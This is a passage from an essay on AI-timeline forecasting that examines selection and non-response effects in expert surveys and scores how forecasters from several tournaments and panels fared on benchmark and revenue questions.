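Selection of this kind adds to the fixed lean b in the error formula for a group's mean, and recruiting more people in the same way won't reduce that lean. Its size depends on when AI arrives. The forecasters in the first example will have been thirty years early if AI arrives in 2060, but they will look prescient if it arrives in 2030, even though they had no better evidence than anyone else.

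The example assumes that everyone has equally good evidence, and critics can't take that for granted. If some people expect AI early because they noticed something others missed, the same entry rule will bring the best-informed people into forecasting. Selection is a reason to give the forecasters' agreement less weight, but it doesn't show that their predicted dates are wrong.

### Who leaves, and which arguments get written

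Who leaves the field can have the same effect as who enters it. Suppose 100 people start working on AI forecasting, and half conclude that AGI will come soon and half that it is far off. Each year, 5% of the first half and 20% of the second half leave for other work. After five years, 55 people remain, and about 70% of them expect AGI soon, although nobody has changed their mind. A survey of only the current members would not detect the effect of these departures.

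Selection also affects the arguments that newcomers read. People who find the case for early AGI convincing may spend years developing it, while those who find it weak rarely write a long rebuttal. Suppose there are 50 good arguments on each side, but people write up 40 of those for early dates and only 10 of those for late dates. A newcomer who reads all 50 written arguments and weighs them fairly will still conclude that the case for early dates is stronger, because most of the arguments for late dates were never written up.

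Published sceptics are also a selected group. Few people bother to write against short timelines unless they think those timelines are badly wrong, so the critics in print are probably more sceptical than the average person who has doubts. A reader who averages the two camps can't assume their biases cancel out, because one camp has far more people doing this work full time.

### Surveys that invite everyone

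One way to avoid selection by belief is to survey people who entered a field for some other reason. AI Impacts surveyed authors at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. These researchers did not have to hold any view about AGI to get a paper accepted.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. A few months later, the Metaculus median for AGI was 2031. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, so selection might explain some of this 16-year gap, as might the different definitions.

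Question wording could also explain the gap. The researchers randomly asked some respondents for the chance of high-level machine intelligence by given years, and asked others for the year by which the chance would reach given levels. The first group's 50% date was 34 years away and the second group's was 17. For questions about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the 50% date was 2116. Because wording can have such large effects, a gap between two groups who answered different questions is poor evidence of selection.

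The survey has a selection problem of its own, because most of the people it invited did not answer. AI Impacts found 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. A recent survey of AI researchers on a similar scale had a 4% response rate. AI Impacts described the topic in its invitation only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people because of their views on risk. It also sent at least four reminders and offered $50, after paid invitations got a much better response in a pilot.

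To find out which groups were less likely to answer, the team looked up public information on random samples of 369 people who had answered and 589 who had not. Researchers in industry responded at 61% of the overall rate, women at 66%, people with at least 1,000 citations at 69%, and people in Asia at 84%. The peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) concludes that most groups responded at similar rates. Industry researchers are an important exception, since some of them have seen AI models that their companies have not released.

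Most of these differences probably had little effect on the forecast dates. In all three surveys with published results, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than those who took theirs in North America. In 2023 the Asian-educated group expected it 11 years earlier than everyone else. If that group were 40% of the people invited and responded at 84% of the overall rate, it would be about 34% of respondents. Correcting for that would make the average forecast less than a year earlier.

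But these checks compare people's backgrounds, and people with the same background can hold different beliefs. If the 85% who didn't respond expected AI ten years later than the respondents did, the average for all the researchers would be 8.5 years later than the survey's. Comparing citations and job types might not reveal this difference.

### Do worried researchers answer more often?

Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about AI's effects gave a median chance of 9% to human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control over our future, compared with 5% among those who had thought "little" or "very little" about them. As Grace and colleagues point out, thinking about a subject may improve a person's estimate, but people may also think about it because they are already worried. Respondents answered only once, so the data can't separate these explanations.

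Critics have also suggested that worried people were more likely to answer, which would inflate the survey's overall median of 5%. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the median is also 5% among people who had thought little or very little about the subject. They are unlikely to have taken a 15-minute survey because they feared AI.

Enthusiasts for AI safety did not produce the headline figure of 5%. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them had given the highest estimates, which is implausible, removing them would shift the median only to roughly the 45th percentile of the original answers, which is also 5% according to AI Impacts.

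Grace accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely than others to take part, and a handful of people wrote to make sure that colleagues interested in safety had received an invitation. Other people refuse because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts asked non-respondents for their reasons, and two of the twelve who replied said they had not responded partly to avoid consequences they expected from the survey, such as campaigns to slow AI progress and attention going to long-term risks instead of systemic problems. Twelve replies out of tens of thousands of invitations are too few to estimate how common such refusals are.

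This defence concerns the median for extinction risk. It doesn't show that respondents' forecast dates match those of the majority who didn't respond. Someone calm about AI risk could still find a survey on AI progress more interesting if they expected rapid progress. Grace suggests measuring non-response by paying some people much more. AI Impacts could offer a random sample of non-respondents much more than $50 and compare their dates with everyone else's. The 2024 survey might have provided newer evidence, but in October 2025 Grace still described its results as "coming soon".

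A survey that advertises its subject is less protected against self-selection. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, AI Digest's survey helps track something like an "AI 2027 worldview". People who find the AI 2027 scenario plausible may be more willing to answer questions about it.

### What the least worried experts knew

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how well they knew several AI safety concepts, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as keeping themselves running. Only 21% said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it.

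The least worried experts were the least familiar with these ideas. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. If so, some sceptics would change their minds after reading more of it.

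The correlations are weak, however. The strongest correlation between familiarity and belief is −0.30, for knowledge of instrumental convergence and agreement with the statement about turning AI off. It accounts for only 9% of the variation in answers. Most experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and their agreement was almost unrelated to whether they knew the concepts.

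Selection could produce the same pattern. People who already worry about AI have a reason to read about AI safety, and they will learn its vocabulary as they read. Similarly, people who know astrological terms are probably more likely to believe in astrology. Field also found that the most worried experts knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so each side was more familiar with the subject it had chosen.

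The sample makes the result harder to interpret. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, but most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the study. Only about ten safety researchers took part, and their answers differed sharply from everyone else's.

| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
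|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

These averages fit the claim that people who choose to work on AGI expect it sooner, though the first statement mixes a view about dates with a view about priorities. In a sample of 111, ten people who know all the terms and hold strong views can also create a weak correlation on their own. Testing Field's explanation would require looking for the same relationship among the academics and industry staff alone.

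### Short readings and changed minds

Experiments can help here because the researcher decides who reads what. Field randomly gave each participant one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, including a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on AI alignment and one from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The fourth was a WIRED article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Participants became slightly more worried after reading, but the change was not statistically significant, and the four texts had similar effects.

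Field takes this as a sign that the experts had settled worldviews. We would also expect this result from a small test of a weak treatment. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text. If we compared only their final answers, a test of this size would reliably detect a difference between two groups only if it were about a full point or more on the five-point scale, and few people change their answers that much after reading one short passage.

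In a larger poll, reported in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, about 500 Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, before and after reading one of eleven arguments. 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average rise was 1.3 percentage points. AI Impacts describes the poll as small and scrappy, and says nobody carefully checked the analysis for errors.

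One of the eleven arguments was a control, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates. The argument from expert opinion did worst of all. One reader of the post noticed that it gave 5% as an example of experts' estimates, while participants started with an average of 24%, so deferring to the experts would have meant lowering their estimates.

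In an earlier round of about 40 people, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument, and three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. After AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates tended to rise. Whether studying the arguments raises or lowers people's estimates may therefore depend on whether they also read counterarguments, which a community that attracts few sceptics might not supply.

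### How to tell selection from learning

Comparing the dates forecasters gave before and after they joined a group can help separate selection from learning, as it can for their errors. Both may contribute. Suppose a group's forecasts now average 2035, while those of the population its members came from average 2060. If the members' recorded forecasts from before they joined average 2045, selection accounts for 15 years of the gap and later changes for the other 10.

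That calculation works only if the population's date has stayed at 2060. In AI Impacts' surveys, researchers' 50% date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023. Someone who became a forecaster in 2022 and brought their date forward by 13 years by 2023 would only have matched the change among the conference authors. Any study of learning therefore needs a comparison group of similar people who did not become forecasters.

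Published forecasts let us trace a few individuals' views over time. Cotra's median moved from 2050 to 2040 between 2020 and 2022, while the conference authors' date had moved by only one year since 2016. She already worked on the subject when she changed her mind, so selection can't fully explain her 2022 date. But she published both numbers after joining Open Philanthropy, and people who never joined the field seldom record a dated forecast.

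Training programmes could collect the missing records with little effort by asking applicants for their AI timelines on the application form, then asking them all again two years later, including those who were rejected or had since left the field. Applicants are already a selected group, so their first answers would show how much selection happens before they apply. Comparing accepted applicants with similar people who narrowly missed a place would help show how much the programme changed participants' views. No programme appears to have published such data.

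The cleanest test of whether studying AI timelines changes people's forecasts would randomly assign some people to study the subject for several months and others to study something unrelated. If the forecast dates have a standard deviation of 20 years, about 63 people in each group would be enough to detect a ten-year shift reliably. Because the organisers' choice of reading could influence the result, it might be worth giving half of the first group a list compiled by sceptics. If both halves moved towards the same date, the reading itself would be a better explanation for the shift than who had chosen it. No experiment of that length seems to exist for AI timelines.

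Some data follow people over time. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and forecasters. Researchers can use its records to check whether people who began with very different views move closer together as evidence arrives, but not to find out what AI specialists believed before they chose their careers. A sceptic who loses interest and stops answering will also be missing from later results unless the institute keeps asking.

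## Forecasts by general crowds and expert panels: did they miss in the same direction?

Deference and selection can explain why forecasters agree, but we need outcomes to tell whether they were wrong. Four large sets of forecasts about AI now have enough outcomes to score. They came from paid forecasters, hobbyists, economists, computer scientists and superforecasters, who had far fewer ties to one another than members of the community the critics have in mind. If they still missed in the same direction, forecasters can share errors without belonging to the same movement.

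Many of the questions concern *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of problems for grading AI models. Forecasters predict the best score any model will have reached by a given date.

### Steinhardt's forecasts on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley invited forecasts on four benchmarks through Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate probabilities. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, and forecasters predicted the best score as of 30 June in each of the next four years. MATH consists of problems from contests for the strongest high-school students, without multiple-choice answers. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two tested how well AI recognises actions in videos and handles images designed to fool it.

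When Hypermind's forecasters made their predictions, the best model scored 6.9% on MATH. They expected 12.7% by June 2022. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence in 2023 that the forecasters thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model got 50.3%. On MMLU, they expected the top score to rise from 44% to 57%, but it reached 68%. Both results fell in the far upper tail of the forecasts. Progress was also somewhat faster than expected on videos, but slower on the images designed to fool AI.

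Bad luck made the MATH forecast look worse. The 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed, so a deadline one day earlier would have produced a much smaller miss. Hypermind's site also limited how widely people could spread their probabilities on some questions. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety about $2,500 to forecast the best MATH score in 2026, and that forecast had no such limit. The 50.3% that AI reached in 2022 was around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast, so Samotsvety had thought it about 75% likely that the best score would still be below that level in 2026.

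Lifland, one of Samotsvety's founders, also entered the Hypermind contest and later called his MATH forecast quite poor. Forecasters with close ties to effective altruism therefore missed in the same direction as Hypermind's crowd. Steinhardt, a machine-learning expert who found the crowd's MATH forecasts surprisingly high, missed in that direction too.

Some forecasters did better in the second year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did about as well, or slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters got MATH roughly right, but the MMLU score was again far above their range. Steinhardt had publicly warned that their MMLU median of about 72.5% was too low, since combining two existing techniques should already give about 74%.

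So crowds don't inevitably underestimate benchmark progress. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month before their questions closed, so Metaculus users had no better information than they did. Raising Steinhardt's MATH forecast for 2023 to compensate for the misses of 2022 would have made it less accurate.

### The Metaculus tournament

Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger set of forecasts from Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved clearly, and Open Philanthropy published an analysis of the crowd's forecasts at the time each question closed. Its author warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results.

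The analysis measures where each outcome fell within the crowd's forecast. If the crowd gave a 30% chance that a score would be below 60%, and the score turns out to be 60%, the outcome is at the 30th percentile. If the crowd is unbiased and judges its uncertainty well, outcomes over many questions should be spread evenly across the percentiles. They cluster at the high percentiles when AI progresses faster than the crowd expected.

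Across all 69 questions, the outcomes were spread evenly enough that the author found no evidence of bias, but this was because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of machine-learning papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, though that could be due to chance.

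The overestimates don't clearly show that forecasters expected too much of AI. Some of the computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the top-ranked ones have none of the chips commonly used for AI. The number of papers that appear in six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of the field. Most of the questions also closed before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

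The crowd was also overconfident when it was too optimistic. More outcomes fell below its 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th percentiles. If the crowd had been calibrated, four times as many would have fallen between the 10th and 50th as below the 10th. The average log score was 0.7, compared with 2.2 for all Metaculus questions with numerical answers. Spreading probability evenly over the possible range scores zero, and about 30% of the forecasts did no better than that.

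Larger crowds did not score better. Most questions attracted between 25 and 100 forecasters, and correlated errors may have made the difference across that range hard to see. If errors correlate at 0.2, the variance formula implies that 25 forecasters are as accurate as 4.3 independent ones and 100 are as accurate as 4.8, so quadrupling the crowd reduces its typical error by only about 5%.

Forecasts on earlier Metaculus questions do not show the same bias. A 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected progress to be too fast. In another set, from late 2019 and early 2020, top Metaculus users and AI safety experts answered 34 questions that have since resolved, and their forecasts showed no sign of bias in either direction. They averaged 1.8 on the 11 numerical questions, much better than the crowd in the later tournament, although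 the questions were different and may have been easier.

### The Persuasion Tournament, three years later

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) covered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change as well as AI. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. In 2025, the outcomes of 38 of those questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred.

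| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The more closely related the four outcomes were, the less surprised the two groups should have been that all four occurred. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would occur, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But better language models helped with all four. If AI could win olympiad gold only when the other three outcomes also occurred, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the gold medal, which was about 1 in 43 for superforecasters and 1 in 12 for experts.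 A group that makes many forecasts should expect a few surprises of that size.

Both groups overestimated progress on two climate technologies, so they weren't sceptical about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters on both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. A tendency to be optimistic about the technologies they study could explain both results, so the experts' better AI forecasts may owe less to insight than they seem to.

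The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which means many of their errors canceled out. The median still was not more accurate than an algorithm that extended the current trend. This is a weak argument for forecasting AI by extending trends, because many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such an algorithm.

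The correlations between participants' accuracy on these questions and their probability estimates for various catastrophes by 2100 were all close to zero. We therefore can't use the misses on AI questions to judge which participants to trust about extinction.

Several of the tournament's AI questions remain open until 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters thought 1% likely and experts 9%. Another is how much the most expensive training run will have cost. According to Planned Obsolescence, both groups expected roughly $100 million to $180 million, while Cotra thought in 2023 that the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. One reader of her post saw the low figures as a sign of groupthink among superforecasters, who seemed to him to defer to each other a lot. Superforecasters are also a community with its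 own habits and a record in geopolitics that may not carry over to AI.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer test, reporting the first three rounds of forecasts from the 339 experts on the panel, known as LEAP. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. They expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days, while the public expected 50%. Of the experts, 23% gave a central forecast of 90% or more.

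AI reached 94% in September 2026, more than three years early, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd, who co-founded the careers website 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025. Although he had expected faster progress than most of its members, he forecast only 32% for the end of 2026.

The experts disagreed widely about many questions, and differences between individuals accounted for about half of the variation in the forecasts. But computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar answers on average. Including a range of professions did not prevent the panel's error on FrontierMath, because most experts in each profession probably missed in the same direction.

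The panel's 2026 forecast for a programming benchmark proved too low even sooner. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard set of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming-contest problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure of 33% soon after the survey closed. The problems change over time and later sets may be harder, but under the question's rules the 2026 result can't be lower than 33%.

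That score comes from only 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. When the question was asked, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. A model that can solve 14% of such problems would get at least five out of 15 by luck about 5% of the time, and the best of several such models would do so more often. On this result alone, the forecast could have been nearly right about the models' ability and still missed the score. Todd gives a later figure of 53% by the end of 2025. If that set also had 15 problems, a model that can solve 14% of them would score that high less than once in 2,000 attempts.

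In April 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which was then 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours at the end of the year and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. It also reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated the horizon of a preview of Claude Mythos at 3 hours 6 minutes. The experts' median implied that the horizon would double about every seven months. If they had used the doubling time of 4.2 months that AISI found in METR's data, they would have forecast about 6 hours.

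Forecast errors were less consistent for economic measures. The panel's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that the companies had reached $100 billion by July. He adds that most forecasters, himself included, expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now, and that it hasn't had one.

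A wrong starting figure in the organisers' survey may have caused one of the panel's misses by giving every member the same error, whatever community they belonged to. Most members expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%. The survey had shown everyone a starting figure of 2%, but Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that a newer version of the source implies about 4.1% for November 2024. Members who expected the starting figure to double therefore underestimated the level but, if Todd's figure is comparable, overestimated the growth, which was about 40%.

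Todd reviewed only some of the panel's questions, and he isn't an impartial scorer, because he has argued since early 2025 that AGI by 2030 is a real possibility. But his ranking matches the order in XPT. He concluded that superforecasters and the public missed by the most, and that AI experts were closer but still expected progress to be too slow.

### One surprise or several?

These results overlap too much to count as four separate failures. Steinhardt's contest and XPT both used MATH and MMLU, and the rapid improvement in language models in 2022 and early 2023 raised scores on many benchmarks at once. Forecasters who didn't foresee that improvement would miss every question that depended on it. Many misses with that one cause don't show that forecasters habitually underestimate progress.

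The panel's misses came later. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models of the older kind. Forecasters had less excuse for this second surprise, because the panel began in June 2025, nine months after the first reasoning models, and its members only had to judge whether the faster trend would last. Todd says he often placed his early forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued.

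Two surprises are weak evidence of a lasting bias. A group equally likely to miss in either direction would guess too low on both questions a quarter of the time. The size of the misses more strongly suggests that Hypermind's forecasters were much too confident, whatever the direction of any bias, since the MATH and MMLU results were far in the upper tail of their forecasts after only a year.

Older surveys also suggest that experts don't always err in the same direction. In 2016, AI Impacts asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 article in Asterisk, judges their forecasts "just right" overall. According to Planned Obsolescence, progress was slower than they expected in games and robotics but faster in language and programming. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in mid-2022, researchers still predicted dates that were years too late for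 some language milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay, which AI could do within months.

In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, more than a thousand researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the seven famous Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, although formal validation could take years. The expert panel had been less sceptical than the surveyed researchers. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

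### Weak incentives and hard benchmarks

Lack of effort might explain these errors. The prizes were small for questions that required a lot of reading, and Todd calls his own panel forecasts rushed. Careless forecasts can also err in the same direction. If people glance at today's score and add a little, their forecasts will be too low whenever progress is fast. One participant recalled that Hypermind's site displayed the current score beside the question. Steinhardt thought effort partly explained why AI experts who made formal forecasts in 2022 did better than his colleagues had done in casual conversation the year before.

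Better incentives did not remove the error. XPT rewarded accuracy, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes, but both groups still underestimated AI progress. Samotsvety's forecasters had good track records, were interested in AI and were paid a high hourly rate, but their forecasts for the MATH benchmark were also too low. Nobody has randomly assigned half of a group to much higher pay and compared the two halves' errors, so we can only guess how much effort matters.

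The choice of benchmarks is a more serious problem. Researchers usually build a new benchmark because existing models either do badly on the old ones or have nearly mastered them. The best score on MATH had been 6.9%, and a record can't fall, so Hypermind's forecast of 12.7% could have been at most 5.8 points too high but as much as 87.3 points too low. Average misses in percentage points will therefore look like underestimates even for an unbiased crowd. Percentiles avoid this distortion, because a well-judged median should be too low only half the time. Open Philanthropy's analysis used percentiles and still found that forecasters had underestimated benchmarks.

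Scores also don't rise in even steps. Todd points out that a move from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, because both double the score, and he admits he hadn't fully appreciated this when he made his early forecasts. Forecasters who extend a straight line from a low score will guess too low if progress works by doubling. They can each make this mistake without having read the same things.

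Organisers also tend to ask about well-known benchmarks, which AI companies have most reason to work on. Some of the gain on MATH came from models that researchers had trained on mathematical text. Progress on such a test may be faster than on a skill that nobody measures. The forecasters should have allowed for that, but their failure to do so doesn't mean they underestimated AI as a whole. Difficulty alone can't explain the pattern, because the crowd expected too much progress on another hard test, the images designed to fool AI.

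### What outsiders' errors imply about the community

Hypermind's paid forecasters, superforecasters, AI researchers and a panel of several professions all missed in the same direction on language, mathematics and programming. Shared evidence explains this better than friendship or a common funder does. The economic advisers in Dietrich and Spiekermann's example likewise all read the same misleading figures. In 2021 everyone could see that scores on MATH were low and had barely risen with larger models, and most people drew the same conclusion.

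The four sets aren't wholly separate from effective altruism, because Open Philanthropy helped fund at least three of them. That funding could affect which questions people answered, but it wouldn't obviously bias their answers towards slow progress.

Critics suspect that the community overestimates the pace of progress. These results neither confirm nor refute that, but they show that outsiders' forecasts are a poor baseline for measuring the community's bias. Suppose a group inside the community expects a benchmark score of 60%, a panel of superforecasters expects 20%, and the result is 50%. Before the result, a reader who treated the panel as neutral would have estimated the community's bias at 40 points, but the group's forecast was 10 points too high.

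Among panel members who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their forecast of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts did, on a scale that ranks technologies by importance. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters now expect METR's 80% time horizon to reach eight hours by 2028, two years earlier than experts do. If AI progress slowed next year, some forecasters whose earlier forecasts were too low would have new ones that were too high, and raising those to correct for past errors would make them worse.

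The table lists the main results, including those where forecasters expected too much.

| Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Progress expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too little |
| Hypermind, 2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | 57% | 68% | Too little |
| Hypermind, 2021 | Images designed to fool AI, June 2022 | 70.4% | Somewhat lower | Too much |
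| Metaculus tournament | Benchmarks | Various | Mostly above the median | Too little |
| Metaculus tournament | Computing power and numbers of papers | Various | Mostly below the median | Too much |
| XPT superforecasters | Four AI outcomes by mid-2025 | 9.7% chance on average | All occurred | Too little |
| XPT experts | Four AI outcomes by mid-2025 | 24.6% chance on average | All occurred | Too little |
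| XPT superforecasters | Cost of renewable hydrogen, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg | Too much |
| LEAP experts | FrontierMath, 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 | Too little |
| LEAP experts | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33%, on 15 problems | Too little |
| LEAP superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion a year | $100 billion a year by July | Too little |

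## Forecasts by people who expect fast progress: how they scored

If the community is biased towards expecting fast progress, its members' forecasts should prove too high once the questions resolve. Enough of them have resolved for a first test. The main ones come from a survey by AI Digest, the scenario *AI 2027*, and the predictions that Ajeya Cotra publishes on her blog. These records overlap because Cotra and some of the people who wrote *AI 2027* also took the survey.

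### AI Digest's survey for 2025

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people (*How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 2025). The organisers reached them through X, their newsletter and their own networks. According to Epoch AI, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly of five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% by 2040. AI Digest's definition covered only cognitive tasks, so these dates aren't directly comparable with the conference authors' forecast of 2047. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

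| Question for the end of 2025 | Figure given to respondents | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contest problems) | 35% | 62% | 82% | Too low |
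| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | Too high |

The respondents did not tend to overestimate progress on benchmarks. Their one clear overestimate was 7 points, while they underestimated OSWorld by 13 points and Cybench by 20. The OSWorld outcome is only a rough guide, because the benchmark's developers changed most of the tasks in July 2025. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but OpenAI did raise it.

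Epoch AI read the reasons a few dozen respondents gave. On Cybench, many had expected AI companies to withhold high scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. The organisers also contributed to the error by telling everyone that the best score so far was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45%.

The revenue question also started from a wrong figure, as the expert panel's question about AI-assisted work had. The organisers used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, but the three companies' true total at the end of that year was closer to $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the right starting figure. The old figure therefore accounts for roughly $6 billion of the $14 billion miss. The rest arose because revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold, which few respondents expected.

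The median FrontierMath forecast came within a point of the outcome because earlier and later forecasts missed in opposite directions. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, which scored about 24% on the benchmark, where the previous best was 2%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. One announcement had moved the typical forecast by about 40 points, which shows how much the respondents relied on the same evidence.

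Respondents judged their uncertainty fairly well. Between 111 and 149 people per question also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. On average across the seven questions, 77% of these ranges contained it, from 58% for revenue to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. Hypermind's forecasters had been far more overconfident on MATH and MMLU. But seven outcomes from a single year are a small sample, and people who forecast high on one question tended to forecast high on the others, so the questions aren't seven separate tests of anyone's judgement.

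### Earlier and later timelines scored alike

Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but neither group was clearly more accurate. On the benchmark questions, those who expected it by 2030 scored −0.014 on average and those who expected it later scored 0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If there were no real difference between the groups, chance would produce a gap at least that large 39% of the time.

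People with short timelines weren't noticeably worse at forecasting the next year than people with later ones. But the later group contained few sceptics. If half of all respondents gave a date by 2030 and 90% gave one by 2040, about four-fifths of the later group expected high-level machine intelligence in the 2030s. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how people who expect it in 2070 would have done.

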